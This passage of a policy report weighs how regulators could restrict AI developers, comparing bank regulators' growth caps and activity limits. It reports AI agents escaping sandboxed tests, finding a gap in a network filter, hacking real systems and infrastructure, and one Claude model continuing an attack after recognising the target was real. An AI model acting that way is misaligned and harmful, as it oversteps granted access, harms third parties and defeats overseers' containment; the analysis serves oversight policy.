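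The three Claude models involved behaved differently. The oldest continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic cautions against drawing strong conclusions from three incidents, and considers them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. A regulator would need to determine whether the network configuration or the model was at fault before ordering a repair, because the two need different fixes.

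Limits on customers could not have prevented any of this. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, so its testers were running a more dangerous version than its customers had. Both accounts come from companies with reputations to protect, although both companies asked METR for an outside review. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta also disclosed a similar incident.

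### Theft of the weights

Restricting customers' access to a model doesn't make its weights harder to steal, and may make stealing them more tempting, because someone who can no longer get an account or copy the model through its answers has fewer alternatives.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that in the July incidents the models compromised parts of the company's internal research infrastructure. OpenAI's accounts describe no theft of model weights, but a human intruder who got that far might have looked for them. Anthropic ran its tests on separate machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, which limits what an escaped model or an intruder can reach.

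After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. A regulator could order the same for a faulty model, or at least limit how many working copies exist and who can load them. With fewer copies of the model, a thief would have fewer places to steal it from. But the developer needs at least one working copy to find and repair the fault, so locking up every copy would suit only a model that the developer doesn't intend to fix.

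### OpenAI's pauses of August and September

OpenAI had already tried a mild restriction on its own use of a model before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and built a monitor that can stop a session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low severity.

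OpenAI went much further after the incident. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided one workload at a time what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

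When OpenAI announced all this on 18 August, it still had its largest planned run of this kind on hold, along with much of the work on Astra, a forthcoming model that it thought might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during development for any model at that level, whether or not the company plans to release it. For a model at the next level down, the policy requires only that OpenAI reduce the risks enough before deploying it.

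OpenAI also introduced a rule for alarms (Fortune, 2026). The monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff must pause the run if they can't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An hour may be too long, because in one of Anthropic's incidents, a malicious software package that Claude had published was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

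The September pause was broader. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in training, which should have been searching a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was fixed and tested the system for other weaknesses.

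Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the wider pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching federal websites that summer. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause ended on 1 October. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

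OpenAI decided how far each pause extended and when it had done enough to resume. Its leaders can also reject the safeguards that its internal advisory group recommends. A regulator would have to make those decisions, but it could use many of the same mechanisms. The US government showed little interest in doing so at the time. President Trump told reporters in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

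### Reaching internal use with an order

An order that limits "deployment" or "users" would miss most of this activity unless it defined those words to include the developer. ARI proposes counting both internal and external use as deployment, and the emergency power in the FRONTIER bill would also extend to internal use. A milder order would need to name each activity it covered.

| Internal activity | What an order could require | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
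|---|---|---|
| Use by staff | A list of permitted users and a monitor that can stop a session | Paused access to one model, then restored it with a monitor |
| Automated research agents | Limits on tools, network access and unattended time | Began monitoring all internal uses that involve tools |
| Tests with safeguards reduced | An independent check that the environment is sealed, including at contractors | Halted runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access |
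| Training | A written safety argument before a run resumes | Paused some runs for two weeks and held back the largest |
| Stored weights | Encryption and a short list of people with access | Encrypted the prototype and restricted access to it |

The order should allow safety work, since the developer can't repair a model that nobody may run. OpenAI made a similar choice in August, when it moved safety and alignment work into its new secure environments first. But safety work can't be completely exempt. The July break-ins happened during tests meant to measure danger, so permitted tests would still need sealed networks and someone watching.

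A written safety argument has limits too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company already had a safety case for the run that went wrong on 20 September, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. A regulator should therefore have somebody test the main assumptions before accepting the document.

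Inspectors would also need to work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes placing four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) at OpenAI to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover a secure room on site, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. An order could require a similar arrangement but let the regulator choose the assessors.

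### What a restriction costs the developer

A restriction first costs the developer sales. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing of 2 November, or about $185 million a day. A restriction that cut sales by 1 percent would reduce revenue by about $1.85 million a day. Profit would fall by somewhat less, because Anthropic would spend less on serving requests.

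The effect of the June suspension is hard to see in Anthropic's revenue figures. The suspension fell almost entirely in the second quarter, when revenue grew by about 144 percent from the quarter before. Growth slowed to about 47 percent in the third quarter, but the suspension probably explains little of the slowdown, because both models were available again by the first day of that quarter. Anthropic had been selling Fable for only three days when the suspension began, and it kept its older models on sale. Nobody appears to have reported what the suspension cost.

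Anthropic's prospectus warns investors in general terms that government actions could cause lost revenue, disruption and reputational harm, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Such a warning protects the company legally but doesn't measure the damage. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) notes that the same document warns of catastrophic risks to humanity.

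Reputation may matter most when a company is raising money. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October to sell shares on Nasdaq. A restriction during a share sale could lower the share price by far more than the lost revenue alone would, since investors would wonder how long it might last and whether more would follow.

Customers who leave may not return when the order ends. In June, customers could stay with Anthropic by moving to an older Claude model. If a regulator had instead withdrawn tool access from every Claude model, customers who depended on agents would have had to move to a competitor. After rebuilding their software, they might have had little reason to switch back.

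The developer must also keep paying for computing capacity that lost customers no longer use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would be about $219 million a day, more than the company's daily revenue in the third quarter. The real schedule may be quite different, but a company with commitments on this scale has planned for rapid growth and would be hurt by anything that slowed that growth.

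Even so, Anthropic could afford to wait out a mild restriction, since Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand. The pressure to fix the fault would come mainly from the prospect of falling behind competitors.

Restrictions on research could hurt a developer more than restrictions on sales. OpenAI says its new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors, and eWeek reports that OpenAI doesn't plan to pass this cost directly to customers. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core business plan as having AI improve AI, and thinks the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A developer that believes this might tolerate months without new customers but hurry to end a pause in research.

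### When it is cheaper to sit out the order

A developer under a restriction can repair the fault or wait for the order to expire. Suppose the repair costs *R* dollars and takes *T* days, the order lasts *L* days if nothing changes, and the restriction costs the developer *c* dollars of profit a day. Repairing costs *R* + *cT*, because the restriction continues during the work. Waiting costs *cL*. Repair is therefore cheaper when:

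*c* > *R* / (*L* − *T*)

If a $20 million repair takes 30 days and ends a 90-day order 60 days early, it is worthwhile only if the restriction costs the developer more than about $333,000 a day. The table applies this to a company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, assuming that each dollar of lost sales reduces its profit by 50 cents. The repair cost, repair time and profit share are invented.

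| Sales lost | Lost profit per day | Cost of repairing | Cost of waiting 90 days | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $92,000 | $22.8 million | $8.3 million | Wait |
| 0.36% | $333,000 | $30 million | $30 million | Equal |
| 1% | $924,000 | $47.7 million | $83.2 million | Repair |
| 10% | $9.2 million | $297 million | $832 million | Repair |

Withdrawing a little-used fine-tuning service might fall in the top row, where the developer would save $14.5 million by doing nothing. The restriction might still protect the public while it lasted. Removing tools from a popular coding product could easily fall in the bottom row.

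A repair can also make the product worse. After the June order, Anthropic's new filter blocked more harmless requests, and some customers may have found Fable less useful. If a repair permanently reduces sales by 0.1 percent, the loss over the first year is about $34 million. Adding that loss to the third row of the table raises the cost of repairing to $81.4 million and removes almost all the advantage of repairing over waiting.

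The developer's incentive to attempt a repair also depends on whether it expects the regulator to accept the result. If it sees only a 50% chance of acceptance, the restriction has to cost it $667,000 a day for the attempt to be financially worthwhile, twice the amount needed if acceptance were certain. A published test for lifting the order would therefore increase the pressure to fix the fault without further restricting customers.

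If an order has no expiry date, repair eventually becomes cheaper than waiting, however small the daily cost of the restriction. In the top row, this happens after about 247 days. The developer may have replaced the model by then, so the order should also cover any successor with the same fault. If even a long restriction would cost less than the repair, the regulator could add a fine that grows each month.

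### Computing power that customers no longer use

Restricting customers' use might free computing capacity for the developer's internal research, which could then produce a more dangerous model sooner. Suppose customers use 60 percent of a company's capacity and research uses 40 percent. An order that cut customers' use by a quarter would free 15 percent of the total. If all of that went to research, research would have 38 percent more capacity.

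No AI developer has been under a restriction long enough for anyone to observe it moving computers from serving customers to research. But a restricted company would have an incentive to do so, since it has to pay for the computers anyway and may regard research as its best route to future sales. Developers can move resources from one purpose to another. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety during its August pause. That use was reassuring, but a company that had lost customers because of an order might choose differently. The company might also have less money for research, although one with $131 billion on hand wouldn't be affected soon.

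The regulator could cap the computing power used for research on more capable models at its pre-order level, and let the developer use capacity freed by the order for repairs, monitoring or older products. This would need good records, because the same experiment can improve both a model's safety and its abilities. A lighter option is to restrict outside use and require reports on internal use. ARI proposes that developers file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own research, and report important changes within four business days. Quarterly reports would be too slow for a 90-day order, so a restricted developer should probably report every week.

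### Faults that too few people would find

Restricting access also leaves fewer users who might notice something wrong. If a model loses 90 percent of its use, a rare fault takes about ten times as long to appear.

Some evidence supports this concern. OpenAI's model for long tasks passed the company's usual tests, and its failures appeared only when staff began using it for real work. But the example also favours a restriction, because limited internal use exposed the failures before any customer had the model.

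Anthropic's review suggests that use alone isn't enough to reveal a fault. The review found six affected runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, so by the rule of three someone would have to examine about 70,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of finding one. Four of the six came from the same test, so the number needed could be higher or lower. Records of the earliest incident had existed since April, but Anthropic found it only when it went looking in July. More users would have produced more records, but nobody was reading them.

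A regulator can make up for some of the lost use by requiring the developer to search its existing logs. If the fault could not cause a disaster, the regulator can also let a small, varied group of ordinary users keep using the model, with their consent and extra monitoring. Neither measure would reveal a problem that occurs only among people the order has excluded, which is a reason to widen access in stages after a repair.

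### Disclosure that brings a restriction

If reporting a fault leads to a restriction, developers may report fewer faults. They might also look for them less carefully, since they can't disclose faults they haven't found. The July incidents came to light partly because Anthropic chose to read its old test records without a regulator telling it to.

So far, the evidence doesn't show developers staying silent about incidents. Anthropic published its account a month after the government lifted the June order, even though it had good reason to fear another order and the victims it had reached had not detected the break-ins. OpenAI could less easily have stayed silent, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack. However, neither company faced a rule that automatically triggered a sanction after disclosure, so we can infer little from their openness in July about how they would behave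 under one.

The best answer is to tie the restriction to the unrepaired fault instead of the report. A developer that reported the fault promptly could have a fixed period to repair it under milder temporary limits, while one that hid it would face the full restriction at once. Similarly, people in aviation who quickly report their own near misses usually escape punishment. The protection can't be unconditional, because a model that is still attacking other companies' systems has to be stopped, however honest its developer has been.

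A developer must also expect to lose more by hiding a fault than by disclosing it. If it expects a one-in-four chance of discovery, the penalty for concealment must be more than four times what it would lose by disclosing. Inspectors can raise the chance of discovery. Condon reports that the evaluator Transluce found signs that agents, apparently from OpenAI, had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

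The FRONTIER bill would require developers to report a loss of control over a model within 72 hours, even if it harmed nobody, but would not give officials subpoena power to check the reports. Assessors working inside the company could do some of that checking if they could read the test records themselves and take concerns to the regulator without the developer's permission.

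## Bank limits on activities and new customers

For decades, bank regulators have restricted banks without closing them. US law ties some limits to a bank's capital and others to the quality of its management. Regulators in Germany, Britain and India have also limited how many new customers a bank may accept, or which ones. These customer limits are the closest precedents for a user cap on an AI model.

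### How US limits tighten as capital falls

Prompt corrective action starts by holding a weakened bank at its current size. Under the statute, printed in GovInfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, an undercapitalised bank may not let its average total assets grow from one quarter to the next. It also needs approval to buy another company, open a branch or enter a new line of business. The regulator can generally approve such a move only after accepting the bank's plan for restoring capital, and only if the move would help the plan succeed. The bank can keep lending and taking deposits in its existing business.

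The plan must state the kinds and amounts of activity the bank will engage in. The regulator must reject a plan that rests on unrealistic assumptions or would noticeably increase the bank's risk, and it generally has 60 days to decide. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee that the bank will follow the plan, but its liability can't exceed 5 percent of the bank's assets. The guarantee lasts until the bank has averaged adequate capital in each of four consecutive quarters. An AI regulator could similarly require a repaired safeguard to pass several tests over some months.

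A bank faces heavier restrictions if its capital falls further or if it fails to submit or carry out an acceptable plan. The regulator must then take at least one action from a list. It can order the bank to change, reduce or end any activity that it considers too risky, make the bank shrink, or require it to dismiss directors and senior executives. The law presumes that the regulator will force the bank to raise capital or merge. It has no such presumption for activity restrictions, so these depend on officials' judgment, even though Congress designed the system to limit that judgment. Senior executives also lose any bonus or pay rise that the regulator hasn't approved, which pressures the people who decide how fast to fix the problem.

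A bank in the lowest capital category needs the FDIC's written consent to make major transactions outside its usual business, lend for highly leveraged deals, amend its charter or make a material change to its accounting methods. The accounting rule stops a bank from improving its capital figures by changing how it calculates them. An AI developer under an order might similarly be tempted to rewrite its own safety tests to get better results, and a regulator could require consent for that too.

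### Limits that respond to poor management

A different US law restricts badly managed companies even when their capital is ample. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 lets a *financial holding company*, which owns a bank, also sell insurance and underwrite securities. The company can use this privilege freely only while all its banks are well capitalised and well managed. Examiners' ratings determine whether a bank is well managed. If a bank falls short, the Federal Reserve notifies the company, which normally has 45 days to agree on how it will correct the problem. Until the problem is corrected, the Federal Reserve may limit the activities of the whole company. After 180 days, it can make the company sell the bank, unless the company chooses to give up the extra activities instead.

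This is closer to what an AI regulator would need, because an examiner's rating of management resembles a finding about a developer's safety team more than a capital ratio does. But such a limit protects the public only if it covers the activity that causes the harm. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress in March 2023 that Silicon Valley Bank had been under these growth restrictions because of ratings it received in the summer of 2022. The bank had still failed earlier that month. The restrictions did not address the long-term bonds it had bought, which lost value as interest rates rose, or its depositors' ability to withdraw their money almost at once.

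The Federal Reserve can also limit the growth of a single company. In February 2018, it capped the total assets of Wells Fargo, whose staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. It removed the cap in June 2025.

### What happened to 569 banks

The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the first serious test of prompt corrective action. GAO's *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011) followed 569 banks that fell into one of the three lowest capital categories between January 2006 and September 2010.

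| Outcome by the end of September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
| Merged or dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund | 46 |
| Open and out of trouble | 30 |

Only about one bank in 20 had clearly recovered. All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, with a median loss of 27.7 percent of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without entering prompt corrective action, and their median loss was 29.1 percent. After allowing for differences in the banks' condition, GAO estimated that prompt corrective action reduced losses by 1 to 3 percent of assets, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

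These figures probably understate the benefit. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay well above the thresholds, and a bank that avoided trouble this way would not appear among the 569. The 90-day deadline for closing a bank also gave buyers time to examine it, which officials said led to higher bids. But some people in the industry thought the system discouraged investors from rescuing a weak bank, because they would lose their money if it closed. GAO assessed the whole package, so its results don't show what the limits on activities or growth achieved by themselves.

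The main weakness was that restrictions came late, because a bank's capital falls only when it records a loss, which happens after borrowers stop paying. Of the 270 failed banks, 40 percent skipped the first set of restrictions because they were already in one of the two lowest categories when they entered the system. Nearly half of the 270 had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less when they failed. Writing and reviewing a capital plan can take 105 days, so more than half of those two quarters could pass before the bank started to carry out its plan.

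Regulators usually identified troubled banks before they failed but were slower to act. GAO found that 82.5 percent of 252 failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list within two years of failing, for a median of 631 days before the failure. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action until the last 180 days. That share fell to about 22 percent for later failures, so regulators did begin to act earlier during the crisis.

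Other indicators gave earlier warning than capital. In GAO's model, a large rise in bad loans (one standard deviation) increased a bank's chance of failing within a year from about 2.8 to 7.8 percent, and lending concentrated in a few sectors increased it to 3.7 percent. GAO recommended that regulators consider triggers based on such indicators, but warned that a sensitive trigger would also impose costly measures on healthy banks.

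Later events strengthened GAO's case. Banks kept failing, and GAO later counted 414 failures between 2008 and 2011. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank both counted as well capitalised until they failed in March 2023, so the capital thresholds never restricted either of them. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank found 31 unresolved supervisory warnings about its safety and soundness, three times the average for similar banks. An AI regulator could also count unresolved warnings, but it would have to prevent officials from issuing fewer warnings to keep the count low. One bank's record doesn't show how well such a count predicts harm.

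### N26 and the monthly cap

N26, an app-based bank in Berlin, was signing up about 170,000 customers a month in 2021, according to Financial Times figures in Computer Weekly's *German regulator imposes limit on number of new customers*. That October, Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, ordered it to accept no more than 50,000 a month. The order also limited lending secured by property to €500 million. According to BaFin's *N26 Bank GmbH* (2021), the bank's rapid growth led to faults in how it managed the risks of its computer systems and outside suppliers.

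BaFin had tried milder measures first. In May 2021, it ordered N26 to repair its controls against money laundering and announced that it would appoint a special commissioner to monitor progress. In June, it fined the bank €4.25 million for reporting many suspicious transactions late. BaFin then imposed the cap, citing a standing power in the German Banking Act. It expected slower growth to free resources for checking customers and monitoring transactions.

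Suppose a bank can properly check 100,000 new customers a month but accepts 170,000. After a year, it has a backlog of 840,000 unchecked customers. If its intake is then capped at 50,000 a month, the same staff can also check 50,000 customers from the backlog each month and clear it in about 17 months. A cap of 100,000 would only stop the backlog from growing. Likewise, if an AI developer's safety team falls behind because of growth, the cap should be well below what the team can handle.

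The special commissioner reported to BaFin on the repairs, and the order let BaFin adjust the limits gradually as N26 improved. In July 2023, BaFin extended the cap because it still found weaknesses in the controls against money laundering, according to Vixio's *Germany Extends Customer Onboarding Cap On N26 Over AML Concerns* (2023). BaFin raised the cap to 60,000 new customers a month in December 2023, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Germany's financial regulator BaFin lifts growth limitations for N26*. It removed the cap on 1 June 2024, almost 31 months after the order became final.

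At its earlier pace, N26 would have added more than five million customers in that time, but the cap allowed about 1.6 million. N26 said it had spent more than €100 million on compliance, infrastructure and staff over the previous two years. The lost growth, the earlier orders and the commissioner's presence presumably all encouraged that spending, and nobody can separate their effects.

Even after these repairs, BaFin imposed new business restrictions and a second monitor on N26 in December 2025, following a 2024 audit and a review of that year's accounts. Bloomberg Law's *N26 Hit With BaFin Monitor in Fresh Setback for Digital Lender* (2025) reports serious deficiencies, particularly in how the bank managed risk and complaints. Banking Dive adds that BaFin required more capital. A developer could similarly fix the fault named in an order while another part of its safety work deteriorated,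 so inspectors should probably stay for a while after the restriction ends. BaFin's first commissioner remained at N26 until the end of 2024.

### Starling, Monzo and the customers they were supposed to refuse

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) used a narrower limit. It let two app-based banks, Starling and Monzo, keep growing but barred them from opening accounts for customers who posed a high risk of financial crime. Each bank applied for the limit voluntarily, though at the FCA's request. The FCA then made the limit legally binding, but both banks broke it thousands of times.

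Starling grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023, and the FCA found that its defences against financial crime had not kept up. The limit on opening accounts for high-risk and higher-risk customers took effect on 17 September 2021. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), Starling then breached it by opening 54,359 accounts for 49,183 of these customers.

The first sign came in July 2022, when Starling found that a faulty control had let 294 people open new accounts after the bank had removed them over financial crime concerns. The bank had filed suspicious activity reports on 161 of them. It fixed the control within a day but took more than a month to tell the FCA. A wider internal review then found thousands of other breaches and established that Starling had never set up a formal programme to monitor compliance.

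An outside consultancy traced the failure to basic management mistakes. Senior managers disagreed about who was responsible for the limit. Nobody told the engineers who had to change the bank's software about it. Some reports to managers dealt with how to get the limit reduced or removed, not with whether it was working.

Starling began daily testing in January 2023, 16 months after the limit took effect, and had automated it by the end of May. Breaches then fell sharply, but the bank didn't report a month without one until April 2024. The limit was still in force in September 2024, when the FCA fined Starling £28.96 million for the breaches and for faults in its checks against lists of people under financial sanctions.

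Monzo's limit began earlier, on 5 August 2020. The bank had made it quick to open an account by collecting little information about customers, and it had stopped verifying most people's addresses. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) reports that applicants gave addresses including Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street and Monzo's own office. Monzo had assumed that its customers would use their accounts in much the same way. As their numbers rose and the bank added business accounts and loans, the gaps in its customer information became more dangerous because it couldn't tell whether a payment was unusual for a particular person.

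By June 2022, Monzo had opened 33,039 accounts in breach of the limit. It had also skipped some of the checks, or run them on incorrect information, for another group of applications connected to 167,444 accounts. The bank estimated that these lapses might have let in 34,262 more high-risk customers.

The FCA required Monzo to appoint an independent reviewer, who tested the repairs over four years. The FCA eased the limit in steps. In December 2021, it let Monzo use a new risk-assessment tool on half of its personal applications, and in June 2023 on all of them. It lifted the remaining requirements in February 2025, after Monzo met the reviewer's last recommendation.

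The following July, the FCA fined Monzo £21.1 million. Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial crime controls in the spotlight* (2025) notes that the FCA added £10 million to its calculation to deter breaches of such limits.

Unlike N26's cap, the limit barely slowed Monzo's growth. The bank grew from 5.8 million customers in February 2022 to more than 12 million in April 2025. Ordinary applicants therefore avoided a long wait, but a bank with a known weakness in its checks had to apply a complicated new rule to millions of people.

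### Kotak Mahindra and the online channel

On 24 April 2024, the Reserve Bank of India ordered Kotak Mahindra Bank, one of the country's largest private banks, to stop accepting new customers through its website and app and to stop issuing new credit cards. People could still open accounts at branches, and existing customers, including cardholders, kept their service.

The fault lay in Kotak's computer systems, where examinations covering 2022 and 2023 had found serious weaknesses in areas such as software updates, control of staff access, data security and recovery from breakdowns. The bank had also suffered repeated outages, the latest on 15 April. The Reserve Bank said the rapid growth in Kotak's digital transactions put further load on systems that were already failing.

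Kotak had to commission an external audit, with the Reserve Bank's approval, and fix the problems that the auditor and the examiners found. The Reserve Bank lifted the restrictions on 12 February 2025, after 294 days, when it was satisfied with the fixes. If an AI developer's service was breaking down under heavy use, a regulator could similarly stop new sign-ups through the consumer app while letting business customers continue to join under contract.

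### How far the comparison with AI holds

| Bank | Limit | In force | Outside check on the repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| N26 | 50,000 new customers a month, later 60,000 | November 2021 to June 2024 | Special commissioner |
| Starling | No new accounts for high-risk customers | From September 2021; still in force three years later | Consultancy and specialist testers |
| Monzo | No new accounts for high-risk customers | August 2020 to February 2025 | Independent reviewer |
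| Kotak Mahindra | No new customers online; no new credit cards | April 2024 to February 2025 | External auditor |

None of the four orders cut off existing customers. Limiting only new business makes sense when the failing control is one that screens new customers or one that growth overloads. It would suit an AI developer that couldn't detect fraudulent accounts. But such a limit leaves existing problems in place, as South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek downloads did. Monzo had to review its existing customers separately, and in January 2021 it expected to close the accounts of more than half of the roughly 53,600 who had failed a check against a fraud database.

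UK banks also have a legal duty to identify each customer, understand what the account is for and look more closely at risky cases. AI developers mostly have no such duty, and outside their trusted-access schemes they may know little more about a user than an email address and a payment card. Starling and Monzo broke their limits despite years of practice at checking identities, so a developer that had to start screening millions of users within days would probably do worse.

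The consequences of a mistake differ even more. One extra bank account may help a criminal launder money, but the bank can freeze it, trace the payments and report the owner. A developer can close an account too, but it can't take back an answer that helped someone make a pathogen. If Starling's 49,183 customers had been users of a model that could give such help, and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of wanting to misuse it that way, the chance of at least one offender would have been about 39 percent. Admitting that many customers by mistake might be tolerable under an order meant to slow growth, but it would defeat an order meant to keep out a single dangerous person.

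People whom a bank turns away can usually apply to another bank with the same duty to check them, but those an AI developer turns away may be able to download an open-weight model without being checked. The bank restrictions also lasted much longer than most AI models stay at the frontier. Even the shortest, Kotak's, ran for almost ten months, which by most measures is longer than open-weight models have recently taken to match the best closed ones. A similarly long order against an AI developer would have to cover its later models too.

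### What an AI regulator could copy

N26's cap was easy to check because the bank only had to count its new customers each month. The British limits depended on about 20 definitions of risk each, which Starling and Monzo had to turn into software and staff procedures. But N26's cap applied to new customers regardless of risk, while the British limits tried to exclude only the people who worried the regulator. A numerical cap is probably better for a developer whose only problem is growing too fast. If the danger comes from particular users, the regulator needs a narrower rule and should expect the developer to make mistakes in applying it.

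The rule should therefore be tested before anyone relies on it. Starling went 16 months without a proper check. A regulator could instead stop all new accounts for a few days and let the developer reopen sign-ups only after inspectors had submitted test applications and seen the system refuse the right ones. The developer would have a strong reason to finish quickly. The order should also name one executive responsible for compliance and require the developer to tell its engineers what the order says, since Starling did neither. Once sign-ups reopened, the developer could send the regulator an automatic daily count and have a day or two to report any breach.

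Penalties wouldn't have prevented Starling's breach. Its managers had failed to organise themselves to follow the limit, and nothing suggests that they chose to break it after weighing the profit against the penalty. The FCA calculated that the bank had earned £900,000 from the customers it accepted in breach of the limit, about 3 percent of the eventual fine. A large fine is useful mainly because it gives other companies a reason to take such an order seriously from the first day.

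The British fines also came too late to correct behaviour during the breaches. The FCA fined Monzo three years after the period of breaches that the fine covered. In that time, an AI developer might have replaced a restricted model several times. A penalty that grows each day, as the FRONTIER bill proposes for emergency orders, would put pressure on the developer sooner.

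## Curbs on brokered deposits

US law also limits a weak bank's access to brokered deposits, which it could use to grow. A third party gathers these deposits and places them with a bank, usually seeking the best insured rate. A bank with ample capital can take any amount of them. It needs permission once its capital falls below that level, and it can't take any once it is undercapitalised.

### Why a weak bank can keep growing

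Suppose a saver has $200,000 to put into a two-year certificate of deposit, an account that pays a fixed rate for a fixed term. A sound bank offers 4.6 percent and a troubled one offers 5.1 percent, which is about $1,000 more a year. Federal insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so the saver would get the money back even if the troubled bank failed, and has no reason to study its loans. A broker can collect money from thousands of such savers and send it to whichever bank pays the highest rate.

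Uninsured lenders would charge more as the bank grew riskier, or stop lending to it. Insured savers do neither, so the bank can fund new loans as long as it pays slightly more than its competitors. The owners keep the profit if the loans succeed, while the insurance fund bears most of the loss if they fail. Owners who have already lost most of their capital have little more to lose, which makes a gamble attractive.

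The FDIC's *Unsafe and Unsound Banking Practices* (2019) gives three reasons why regulators began to worry about brokered deposits. Banks could use them to fund rapid growth in risky assets without adequate controls. A bank already in trouble could use them to try to "grow out" of its problems, which made the eventual loss larger. And brokers or their customers could withdraw the money suddenly when they found a better rate or heard bad news about the bank.

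Penn Square Bank, the classic case, used brokered deposits to grow from $30 million in assets in 1977 to $436 million when it failed in 1982, or about 71 percent a year. Much of the growth was in risky loans to small oil and gas producers. The failure led to what was then the FDIC's largest payout of insured deposits.

In 1984, the FDIC and the regulator of savings and loan associations tried to restrict insurance for deposits placed through brokers. A federal appeals court ruled in January 1985 that the law didn't allow this. Congress enacted a narrower curb in 1989, Section 29 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, and in 1991 tied it to the thresholds for prompt corrective action.

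### Section 29 and the rate caps

| Capital category | Brokered deposits | Interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | Unlimited | No cap |
| Adequately capitalised | Only with a waiver from the FDIC | Capped |
| Undercapitalised or worse | Banned | Capped |

The FDIC can grant a waiver only if it finds that taking the deposits would not be an unsafe or unsound practice for that bank, and it cannot grant one to an undercapitalised bank. Under the U.S. Code's *Brokered deposits*, renewing a deposit counts as accepting a new one, so a bank can't avoid the curb by rolling over existing deposits. As an exception, a bank that the FDIC has taken over as conservator may accept brokered deposits for up to 90 days if it needs them to pay its depositors and other obligations.

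Without the rate caps, a bank that lost its brokers could hire its own staff to telephone the same savers and offer the same high rates. Congress had heard evidence about such "money desks" and feared that they would make the curb useless.

The current formula dates from a rule that the FDIC approved in December 2020 and that took effect in April 2021. FRED's *Treasury Yield*, a data page of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, states it in full. For a deposit with a fixed term, the national rate cap is the higher of two figures:

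- the national rate + 0.75 percentage points
- 1.2 × the yield on US Treasury debt of similar maturity + 0.75 percentage points

The national rate is the average rate that banks and credit unions pay on that type of deposit, weighted by their share of deposits. For deposits it gathers locally, a bank can instead use a cap of 90 percent of the highest rate offered in its area.

### A bank that slips from 10.3 to 9.6 percent

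A hypothetical bank has $800 million in risk-weighted assets and $82.4 million in capital, a ratio of 10.3 percent. It loses $5.6 million on bad loans, and the ratio falls to 9.6 percent, which moves the bank from well capitalised to adequately capitalised. In the same month, $60 million of its brokered deposits fall due.

The bank doesn't have to return any brokered deposits early, but it can't renew them without a waiver, so a $5.6 million loss has left it with $60 million to find. If it repays the money from cash, the ratio stays at 9.6 percent, because cash carries no risk weight. If it sells $60 million of ordinary business loans at full value, its risk-weighted assets fall to $740 million and the ratio rises to 10.4 percent, making the bank well capitalised again. But if buyers pay only 95 cents on the dollar, the loss leaves the ratio at 9.99 percent, just under the threshold.

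The bank could also try to attract the money directly. FRED gives a two-year Treasury yield of 4.56 percent for November 2026. If the national rate on two-year certificates is 1.6 percent, close to the 1.61 percent that YCharts' *US 1-Year CD Rate* gives for one-year certificates in January, the first figure is 1.6 + 0.75 = 2.35 percent and the second is 1.2 × 4.56 + 0.75 = 6.22 percent. The cap is the higher figure, 6.22 percent. If the best local offer were 5 percent, the local cap would be 4.5 percent, which wouldn't help the bank because it is lower than 6.22 percent.

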